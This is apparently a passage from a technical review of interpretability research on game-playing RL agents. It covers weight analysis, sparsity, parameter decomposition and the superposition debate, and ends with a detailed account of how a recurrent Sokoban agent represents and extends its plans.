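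In the toy Catch agent, unit h1 has a weight of +1 on the ball's column b and −1 on the paddle's column p. These weights show that in every state h1 computes ReLU(b − p), the ball's column minus the paddle's, cut off at 0. The spare unit h3 = ReLU(b) could mislead a probe or an input test, but its outgoing weight to every action score is 0, so it can't affect the move.

The weights also show that the result from copying h2 alone was false. Copying it switched on an extra part that outputs the smaller of h1 and h2. The row for h2 is (−1, +1), the negative of h1's row, so the two units are never both positive and the extra part outputs 0 in every real state.

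Most units don't receive game variables directly. Suppose the agent first computed v1 = b + p and v2 = b + 2p, and h1 then had the weights (3, −2) on v1 and v2. These weights look meaningless until we multiply them through:

3(b + p) − 2(b + 2p) = b − p.

If one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, with nothing in between, then W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x. The single matrix W₂W₁ therefore maps the input directly to the later units. Any number of such layers can be combined this way, and so can convolutional kernels.

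The coordinates of such an in-between layer have no inherent meaning. For any invertible matrix M, the weights MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ give the same product as W₁ and W₂, so infinitely many other pairs could replace v1 and v2 without changing the agent. Much the same is true of a transformer's residual stream, a shared list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

A ReLU layer is different because it cuts each unit off at 0 separately, so mixing two units changes what the network computes. Even there, doubling every weight into h1 and halving every weight out of it would leave the network's output unchanged. The size of a single weight therefore means little, and the product of the weights along a whole path is what counts. A weight's size also depends on the scale of the input. If the ball's position were given in pixels, with 32 pixels to a column, its weight would be 1/32 instead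 of 1.

In *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rescaled the inputs for this reason before examining the first-layer weights of networks that control a humanoid robot. The inputs include the position and speed of 29 joints, so each weight can be traced to a known input. They averaged the absolute weights from each joint over 128 units and 50 training runs. The waist and hips had the largest weights, followed by the rest of the legs and then the arms, whether the robot had learned to walk, dance or do a spin kick.

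Such averages show which inputs have strong connections, but not how the network combines them. In the toy agent, the ball and paddle would get equal averages, and without the signs, we couldn't tell that the network subtracts one from the other. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a walking network trained by imitation, and suggest that it reflects the robot's body rather than the training method. However, this network was trained to imitate one of the reinforcement-learning networks, so it isn't independent evidence.

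### Paths that depend on the state

Multiplying matrices straight through a ReLU gives wrong answers. For b = 1 and p = 3, it would make the toy agent's score for "right" −2, but the actual score is 0 because h1 is inactive. The correct map for a state s is

W₂D(s)W₁,

where D(s) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The path from the ball to the score for "right" exists only when the ball is to the right of the paddle.

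A layer of 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) patterns of active units, each with its own map. Many recurrent networks also have gates, which multiply one activation by another. A half-open gate halves the strength of the path through it, so the map can change at every step.

Researchers can run the network on one state, record which units are active, and multiply the weights along the paths through those units. The result is exact for that state and for nearby states with the same units active. Alternatively, they can study connections that stay simple, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* does with the kernels between a Sokoban agent's channels, or look for networks with few paths.

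### A Pong agent with three active units

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports a Pong agent with very few paths. Norton left the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the layers after them. The convolutional layers produce 3,136 activations, which feed a fully connected layer of 64 units and then a second fully connected layer. The network computes both the action scores and the value estimate from this second layer.

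Pong scores run from −21 to 21. After 200 million training steps, one agent with frozen convolutional layers had reached a best score of 19.2 with only three active units in its first fully connected layer, counting a unit as active if its average activation exceeded 0.01. Agents whose convolutional layers were trained had 58 to 64 active units. Some of the frozen agents had one or two, but they lost more points than they won, with scores from −0.9 to −11.5.

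Norton used the Fisher ratio to measure how well each of the three units separates the agent's actions. The ratio compares the distance between a unit's averages for different actions with its variation within each action. A ratio near 0 means that the unit alone gives almost no information about the action.

| Unit | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
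| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Unit 54 barely separates the actions, yet removing it lowered the score from 19.4 to 7.4. Norton explains this through the shared value output, arguing that units 42 and 47 mainly support the choice of action and unit 54 mainly supports the value estimate. A small network given all three activations could predict the value estimate almost perfectly (r² = 0.993).

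This explanation is not established. In the tests, the agent always took the action with the highest score, and the value output did not affect that choice, so a wrong value estimate couldn't lose a point. If removing unit 54 makes the agent play worse, it must do so by changing the action scores through the second fully connected layer. The value output may explain why training kept the unit, but it doesn't explain the 12 lost points. Unit 42 correlates with the value estimate about as strongly as unit 54 does, and it also separates the actions well.

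A unit that is useless on its own can still be essential in combination with others. Suppose an agent had two units, u1 = b − p + r and u2 = r, where r varies independently of the correct move, and chose its move from u1 − u2. The Fisher ratio of u2 would be about 0, but without u2 the agent could not cancel r and would often move the wrong way.

Unit 54 might instead act as a nearly constant offset that the second layer relies on. If so, setting it to 0 would do damage, but replacing it with its average would do little. For each frame, multiplying the weights along the open paths from unit 54 to the action scores would show which actions the unit favours.

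Having few active units also doesn't make their input weights readable. The three units have about 9,400 input weights, and each weight multiplies a random feature of the picture. An active unit also may not affect the agent's score. In Freeway, one agent scored 22.0 with four active units and 21.9 after Norton removed all four. A player can score well in that game by always moving up.

### Small subnetworks in DreamerV3

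DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its behaviour on imagined sequences. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes its state as a recurrent memory and a random part. The network infers the random part from the current observation or, during imagination, predicts it without one.

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) looks for the weights that this memory needs. It extracts subnetworks with a differentiable method, which uses gradients to choose which weights to keep. The resulting binary mask multiplies each weight by 1 or 0. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full performance on the task. The study also used the subnetworks to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

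These results show that a very small set of weights is enough for the task. They are weaker evidence that the full network normally relies on the same set, because searching for a mask is a kind of training. Norton cites earlier work showing that a search can find subnetworks that perform well even in random networks. In DreamerV3, masks also improved copies of the network that hadn't finished training, so choosing which weights to remove can add ability as well as reveal what was already there.

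A useful control would be to search for an equally small mask in an untrained DreamerV3. If that mask also performed well, the 0.16% figure would be weak evidence about what training had built. The successful edits are better evidence that the selected weights matter in the full network. However, an edit can change behaviour through weights that normally contribute little, just as a large activation in channel 55 could redirect the maze agent.

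### Separable modules in MiniGrid agents

Researchers can train a network to keep its parts separate instead of searching a finished network for a small part. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this with agents for MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agents had to reach a goal among moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions, or go to the correct one of two keys. Their inputs were the positions of objects relative to the agent, and their policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 units.

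The researchers gave every unit a position on a plane and penalised long connections. Apart from a constant subtracted from the distance, a weight w between units at distance d adds

log(d|w| + 1)

to the penalty. The logarithm makes one large weight cheaper than two weights of half the size, which pushes small weights towards 0. During training, the researchers also swapped units within a layer whenever this shortened important connections. They then removed the smallest weights and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

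The networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, which both need. By the time modules appeared, the networks had about 89% to 97% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty. Average success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

To test a module, Soligo and colleagues replaced all its weights with −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. But the test is easy to pass if a module includes the connections into the scores for "up" and "down", because large negative weights there will suppress those moves almost regardless of what the rest of the module does. The share of moves ending in failure in the obstacle tasks is more informative. It didn't rise, which suggests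 that the remaining modules could still steer.

Reversing the signs of a module's weights did more harm than setting the weights to −50. For one module in the key task, up and down moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. With weights of −50, there were 9 successes for every failure, and with reversed signs there were 103 failures for every success. The module's weights therefore determine both how often the agent moves along the axis and in which direction.

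The same method exposed a flaw in a Pong agent. The agent's few remaining connections included strong ones from the opponent's position, so Soligo and colleagues could suspect a shortcut without guessing which object to hide. This finding agrees with the experiments in which Pong agents failed once the opponent's paddle vanished or stood still. When the researchers retrained the agent without the opponent in its input, it played only slightly worse.

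However, training with the penalty produces a different network, so its modules are not evidence that agents trained without the penalty have modules. The inputs also made the separation easy because they listed each object's position along each axis separately. An agent that sees pixels would first have to compute those positions, perhaps with weights that every module shares.

### Other ways to make weights readable

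Researchers have tried bilinear layers in both game agents and language models. The published tests of weight-sparse training and parameter decomposition use language models or small artificial networks.

**Bilinear layers.** A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of passing one sum through a ReLU. Suppose a unit computes (b − p)(b + p). This equals b² − p², so the unit adds the square of the ball's column and subtracts the square of the paddle's. Any such product has the form xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, and it splits into

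xᵀBx = Σ λᵢ(fᵢ·x)².

Each fᵢ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λᵢ gives the strength and sign of that pattern's contribution. The formula holds in every state, with no units switching on and off.

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) built an agent this way. On four games, including Maze and Heist, it learned about as well as a similar ReLU agent, and sometimes better. They then trained a probe to detect cheese at one square of the maze and split the preceding layer's weights into the patterns that feed the probe. The strongest positive pattern responded most at the cheese but also elsewhere. The strongest negative pattern cancelled much of the response elsewhere, so the two together worked as a cheese detector.

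One of the study's ablations removed nothing. Oozeer and colleagues kept only the top two patterns for each channel, and the agent recovered full performance. But a product of two weighted sums never has more than two nonzero eigenvalues, so there were no other patterns to remove. Keeping only one pattern for each action in the last hidden layer did remove patterns, and the agent still solved nearly all its mazes.

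Depth remains a problem because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the formula. Four layers give a polynomial of degree 16 in the input. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that bilinear language models perform comparably to standard ones, but that the full table of coefficients can be impractical to write out for a deep network. The paper works with a separate table for each layer instead.

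**Weight-sparse training** forces most of a network's weights to be exactly 0. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how a language model trained this way on Python code closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two units in the first layer detect a quotation mark and classify it as single or double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The few connections involved can do the task alone, and the model fails at it without them.

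*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for such tasks are about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in ordinary models with the same prediction error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time.

Sparse models, however, take much more computation to train, and Barez and colleagues report that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Most of the game agents described so far are smaller than that, so their size shouldn't rule out trying the method. The drop in success in MiniGrid suggests that sparsity may make an agent less capable, as it does language models.

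**Parameter decomposition** splits a trained network's weights into parts. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each part should be simple, spanning few matrices and few independent directions.

The three requirements don't determine whether the toy agent has two mechanisms or one. Its first layer has the rows (+1, −1) for h1 and (−1, +1) for h2. One decomposition makes each row a separate part. Another has a single part, which computes b − p and sends it to h1 with a plus sign and to h2 with a minus sign. Whenever the ball isn't directly above the paddle, each decomposition needs exactly one part, and every part in both is as simple as possible.

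*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and added a harder test. For each input, an adversarial search looks for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded parts, wholly or partly. Training then adjusts the parts until even these removals do little harm. This guards against parts that seem unnecessary only because their effects cancel. The researchers used the resulting parts to trace how the model chooses a pronoun's gender and closes brackets, and to manually change its predictions about emotion.

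They argue that the method can be applied to any architecture, so a game agent is a natural next test. A game would also supply variables for labeling the parts.

### Do units mix unrelated features?

Reading weights unit by unit works best if each unit has one function. A polysemantic unit responds to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation for such units has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. This works when few features occur at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

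*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, the units v1 = b + p and v2 = b + 2p each mix the ball with the paddle, but this isn't superposition because there are as many units as variables.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find the best-known example, in which an image network's car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. He argues that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. He also retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

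He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a large language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. These audits are preliminary, and he acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements from a related mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many blocks of units, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the units were enough to distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. Some units were still polysemantic.

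Two other pieces of work from November support part of this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once. One unit made the same contribution for two unrelated inputs, helping produce the name "John" for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel.

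In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the units of the layers that read from it, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, both sides may have been describing different parts of the same network.

Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom also work at Goodfire, doubt that units are the right parts to study. They argue that units and attention heads don't always correspond to separate computations, and they found attention computations spread over several heads.

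inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement of weak activations on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the original test had left untouched an expert that is always on. Once inneratom-ai counted its units too, the share kept under the original rule was about 18% instead of 7.8%. When all the units were ranked together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit.

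This is good evidence that a complete circuit in a large model may involve too many units for a person to follow, but it isn't evidence that the units are polysemantic, since 286,000 units could each have one clear function. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate.

All of these measurements come from image or language models, and small game agents differ from them in important ways. Pong has about five relevant variables, which even a layer of 64 units can represent separately. The agent also needs the positions of the ball and paddle in nearly every frame, so the two would interfere constantly if they shared units. Linsefors notes that a network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition. It is less clear that an agent can do without superposition when it has few channels and the game has many kinds of objects.

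This doesn't guarantee legible units, however. The Heist agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* used the same channels for all its targets. The targets are related objects, so the overlap fits Cammarata's view better than an arbitrary mixture would, but a researcher still can't identify the target by which channel is active. In Norton's ordinary Pong agents, 58 to 64 units were active for about five variables. A researcher reading those weights would probably have more trouble with one variable spread over many units than with many variables packed into one unit.

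## A Sokoban agent studied with all of these methods

Between 2019 and 2025, researchers used behavioural tests, probes, activation edits and weight analysis to study one kind of agent, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. They wanted to know whether it plans, meaning that it works out a sequence of moves before making the first one.

### The game and the network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 grid, including the border wall. A program generates hundreds of thousands of levels, so memorising solutions doesn't help.

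*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent and sorted the levels by difficulty. Unfiltered levels come straight from the generator. Medium levels are those that a weaker trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and hard levels are those that a stronger network also failed to solve.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent layer with gates that control what it keeps in memory, and a ConvLSTM computes those gates with convolutions. DRC(3,3) has three ConvLSTM layers and runs the full stack three times per move, using the same weights each time. Researchers call each pass a tick. The network therefore applies nine layers of computation before each move, and its memory carries over to the next one.

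Each layer has 32 channels the size of the board, so every position in a channel corresponds to a square. The layer stores a cell state c and a hidden state h, and updates them by

c = f × c_old + i × j

h = o × tanh(c).

The network computes the four gates f, i, j and o from the picture, the layer below and the layer's own previous h, using 3-by-3 kernels. The gates f and j lie between 0 and 1, while i and o lie between −1 and 1. The network also passes the average and maximum of each channel to the next tick, so distant squares can affect each other quickly. After the last tick, a layer of 256 units produces the policy and the value estimate.

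Guez and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method. Unlike AlphaZero, the network had no model of the game's rules and no search procedure, so any planning had to develop inside it during training.

### Signs of planning in the agent's play

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new unfiltered levels, compared with 96% for a large network without memory. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven.

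To test the effect of extra thinking time, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level. The picture doesn't change during these moves, so the network gains only time to compute. The share of medium levels it solved rose by about 5%. An LSTM agent without convolutions did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters. Six idle moves let it solve another 4.7% of medium levels. Without the idle moves, it pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four moves too early. The extra computation apparently kept it from pushing the nearest box onto a target before checking whether that would block another box.

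The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every move costs 0.1 points. Most circles began in the first five moves of a level, and making the agent idle for six moves removed about 75% of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced each circle with as many idle moves as it had taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then took the same path as before for 30 moves or more. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute.

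These results are consistent with planning, but Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out a heuristic that takes several steps to compute. For example, a network that gradually marked the squares where a box would get stuck would also perform better with extra ticks, even though it never worked out a sequence of moves.

### Probes for future moves

If the network plans, its activations should contain the plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it square by square in another trained copy of DRC(3,3). They gave each square two labels:

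- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never".

The game doesn't store these variables, so the researchers could label them only after the level ended, by looking back at what the agent had done. The probe for a square used only the 32 cell-state activations at that position, so it had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible labels.

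These probes did far better than probes on the input in all three layers. Including the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved them, although it considerably improved the probes on the input. The information about a square's future is therefore located at that square's own position in the network. In the other copy, Taufeeque and colleagues' best probes reached an F1 of 86.4% for box movements and 72.3% for agent movements.

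When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. In their examples, some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at once. A few ran into an obstacle and then changed course. They likened the process to a parallel search from both ends, but they based this on selected examples.

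They also held the agent still for five moves, and the probes' F1 rose over the 15 extra ticks. The labels record what the agent eventually did, so the rise shows that the network was settling on its later moves. It doesn't quite show that the plan improved, because a bad plan would score just as well if the agent then followed it. However, the higher solve rate after idle moves suggests that the network was settling on better moves.

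During training, the agent began to benefit from idle moves around the time the probes began to work. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

### Steering the agent

Bush and colleagues used the probes' directions to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the desired move to those at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random directions of similar size as a control.

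| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

With the random directions, the agent still solved about 30% of the agent-route levels by the chosen route, though the rate varied widely between directions. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from simply disturbing the short route, although a merely confused agent would rarely solve a level by a chosen route.

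Taufeeque and colleagues tested single moves instead. They changed the activations just enough for the probe to predict a different direction, then checked whether the agent went that way. The box probe succeeded in 43.7% of cases on average. The agent often would not push a box into a position from which the box could never reach a target, so they also counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. By this looser measure, the box probe scored 77.8% and the agent probe only 20.7%.

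The two teams seem to disagree about the agent probe, which steered the agent almost perfectly in Bush and colleagues' levels. The difference is probably due to the levels. Bush and colleagues tested the probe in levels where the agent had to walk to another region before pushing anything, whereas in ordinary play the planned box movements largely determine where the agent walks. Taufeeque and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their agent probe did control the route in a special level with two equally good walking routes.

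A change to the plan did not last in their network. In an almost empty level, they imposed a winding route for a box during the first four moves. The agent followed this route while they imposed it, then switched to a simpler one as soon as the intervention ended. The network evidently keeps recomputing the plan, so Bush and colleagues' repeated edits show what the agent does while the change is maintained.

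Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent has a plan that causes its moves. They also thought that the evidence as a whole strongly suggested search, meaning that the network evaluates several plans by predicting their outcomes and selects the best. They based the case for search mainly on the agent's behaviour, because the probes provided very little evidence of it. They had not found several plans represented at the same time, or any mechanism that selected between them.

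### Reading the plan from single channels

Sparse autoencoders were unnecessary for this network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on the last layer and found features that were active when the agent moved in a particular direction, but then found that single channels indicated the direction more accurately. For upward moves, the channel's F1 score was 91.7%, compared with 84.1% for the autoencoder's feature.

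*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by a team that again included Taufeeque, builds on this observation. The researchers examined all 96 hidden-state channels of the same network by eye and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a square from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | a square from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
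| Combined path | 29 | future movements in two or more directions |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | the agent's next move |
| Next action everywhere | 4 | the same move, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means a box on that square will go right. Some channels use negative values instead. Most are also shifted by about one square from the true position, so the researchers had to correct for this before comparing them with the board.

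The network has several channels for each direction, so it can store plans for different times. The short-term channels predict movements up to about 10 steps ahead, and the long-term ones about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box must go right from a square, and another must later go down from the same square. A short-term channel marks the move right, and a long-term channel marks the later move down. While the first move is pending, the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel through its j gate. After the first push, this inhibition ends and the stored "down" passes into the short-term channel.

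### Collapsing the encoder into one kernel

After finding the channels that held the plan, the researchers could look for the weights that put it there. The first weights to examine are those of the encoder, which turns the picture into 32 channels for the ConvLSTM layers. In this copy of the network, the picture has one coloured pixel per square, and the encoder is two convolutional layers with 4-by-4 kernels.

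The encoder has no ReLU, so its kernels can be multiplied together like matrices. Let x be the picture, W₁ and W₂ the encoder's kernels, b₁ and b₂ its biases, and W_o the 3-by-3 kernel that connects the encoder to a layer's o gate. With ∗ for convolution, the picture contributes

W_o ∗ (W₂ ∗ (W₁ ∗ x + b₁) + b₂) = A ∗ x + b

to the gate, where A = W_o ∗ W₂ ∗ W₁ and b collects the constant terms. Two 4-by-4 kernels in a row cover 7 by 7 squares, and the 3-by-3 kernel extends this to 9 by 9. The result is a single 9-by-9 kernel for each gate and channel, with one weight per square for each of the three colours. It gives the exact contribution of the picture except near the board's edges.

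This formula no longer includes the encoder's 32 channels, and the combined kernels respond directly to boxes, targets and the agent. In the box-movement channels that the researchers show, a box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, while a target activates squares on the side from which a box would arrive. One of the "right" channels instead responds only to boxes and the agent.

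### How a plan grows

From these kernels and those between the path channels, the researchers reconstructed an algorithm:

1. **Start.** The encoder's kernels activate a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. **Extend.** Kernels between path channels lengthen these segments by one square at a time. In a "right" channel, the forward kernel copies activation to the next square on the right, where the box will be after the push. The backward kernel copies it to the left, where the box must have come from.
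3. **Turn.** Other kernels copy activation from one direction's channel into another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path usually continues straight ahead while it can.
4. **Stop.** The encoder and the object channels add negative values at targets and obstacles, which keep the path from running past a target or through a wall.
5. **Prune.** When a path hits an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it and weaken it square by square.
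6. **Choose.** On each square, the short-term box channels for different directions inhibit one another until the strongest is left. The long-term channels take no part in this, so plans for later survive.

Working from both ends can take fewer extensions. Suppose a corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, so the box must move right from each of squares 1 to 6. The encoder activates squares 1 and 6. After one extension, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active, and after two, all six are. Extending from the box alone would take five extensions.

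Pruning lets the network recover from a wrong turn. The researchers traced this in a 20-by-20 level where the path growing back from the target reached a fork. The path first continued straight up, because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back to the fork and weakened the "up" path until the alternative became stronger. The new path then met the one coming from the box.

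To act on the plan, the network copies each planned push into an agent-movement channel, shifted to the square where the agent must stand to make the push. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which find a route from the agent to the box. Four channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four others copy that move across the whole board, where the final layers read it. After the move, the network deletes the completed step from the plan in response to the new picture.

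### Testing the account

The researchers first tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute its activation, which keeps activations closer to normal than holding the channel at zero would. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. It fell by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

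This test measures what the network must store between steps, not how much each channel affects a move. The eight next-action channels are among the 37, even though they control almost every move, because the network can recompute their values each time.

In the second test, the researchers edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action. They tested this on 10,000 moves and counted a move as a success if they could make the agent go in at least one alternative direction.

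| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action everywhere | 99.7% |
| Next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels lie just before the output. The box-movement channels have only a small advantage over the box probe, with margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 points, although the earlier paper reported a lower score of 77.8% for that probe. The agent-movement channels do much better than the agent probe but still fail in nearly half the cases. The researchers attribute these failures to moves where the agent is pushing a box and the box channels determine the action.

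*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion fits the agent probe but is too strong for the box probe, which works almost as well as the channels.

Other experiments tested individual steps of the algorithm. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. Normally, plans for both routes appear at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other. When they set the kernels between the "right" and "down" channels to zero, both plans remained active. This is direct evidence that the network uses those kernels to choose between the plans, at least in this level.

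To test pruning, the researchers reversed the sign of the negative values at the wall in the 20-by-20 level. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, wherever a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative value. Reversing the sign prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions.

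The researchers also used this account to fix a failure on large boards. The network's final layers accept only 10-by-10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that predicts the next move. The network could then solve the winding level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40, because the activations faded along the longer paths. After the researchers strengthened the kernels that read the hidden states, the network solved the 40-by-40 version.

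The study gives two figures for how much strengthening this took. The main text reports that multiplying the weights by 1.4 was enough, but in the appendix, a factor of 1.2 worked and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. The appendix is probably right, since its account is more detailed.

The repair supports the idea that these kernels extend the plan, because the researchers used that idea to predict which weights to strengthen. But strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so other channels must also contribute to long plans in some way that the algorithm leaves out.

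### Other copies and other agents

All of these tests used one trained network. The researchers also examined four others, trained from different random starts. Labelling their channels by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers labelled a channel automatically if it predicted movements in one direction well enough. This method found 28 to 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each network, compared with 38 in the original. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed clear inhibition between directions. The researchers compared the channels and averaged kernels but did not repeat the memory and editing tests, so the results show a similar structure but don't establish that it has the same causal role.

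In the original network, the pattern of inhibition appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. This fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit from idle moves appeared within the first 70 million steps.

Planning may also depend on how the network divides its computation. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes to four larger recurrent Sokoban networks, with one, two, four and eight layers. The networks solved almost the same share of levels, but the results suggest that the shallower ones plan less before each move and make up for it over the following moves.

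Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without memory and in a DRC agent for a small version of Pac-Man. Their method was less successful in a small game where two agents choose between three corridors, described in the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* A probe on one agent's activations predicted the other's choice with an F1 of 0.903 by the fifth step, up from chance at the start. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did not change the agent's route, so the test gave no evidence that the agent used this information in the form the probe found.

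### What remains unexplained

The account covers a large part of the Sokoban network, but the researchers call it partial. They cannot say how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another. A tiny change, such as moving the agent one square or altering an obstacle, sometimes makes it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

The 21 unlabelled channels probably also carry information about the agent's future movements. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and those movements. For the unlabelled channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 40%, compared with 16% when they used only the board. For the combined path channels, the figures were 48% and 23%. Adding future movements improved the prediction by about the same amount in both groups, so the path channels are less distinct from the rest than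 the labels suggest. This could partly explain why removing the other channels' memory still lowered the solve rate by 10.5%.

The labels depend on judgement. The researchers' automatic method recovered the box and agent channels they had labelled by hand with an F1 of only 73.7%. Some of the disagreement may come from the automatic method, but nobody has reported whether a second person would assign the same labels.

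The clear forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels differ from these patterns, often by a shift or an extra square. The averages also combine kernels for all four gates, although the network multiplies some of those gates together. The account largely omits the cell state c, yet replacing c with its average at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by 21%.

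### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

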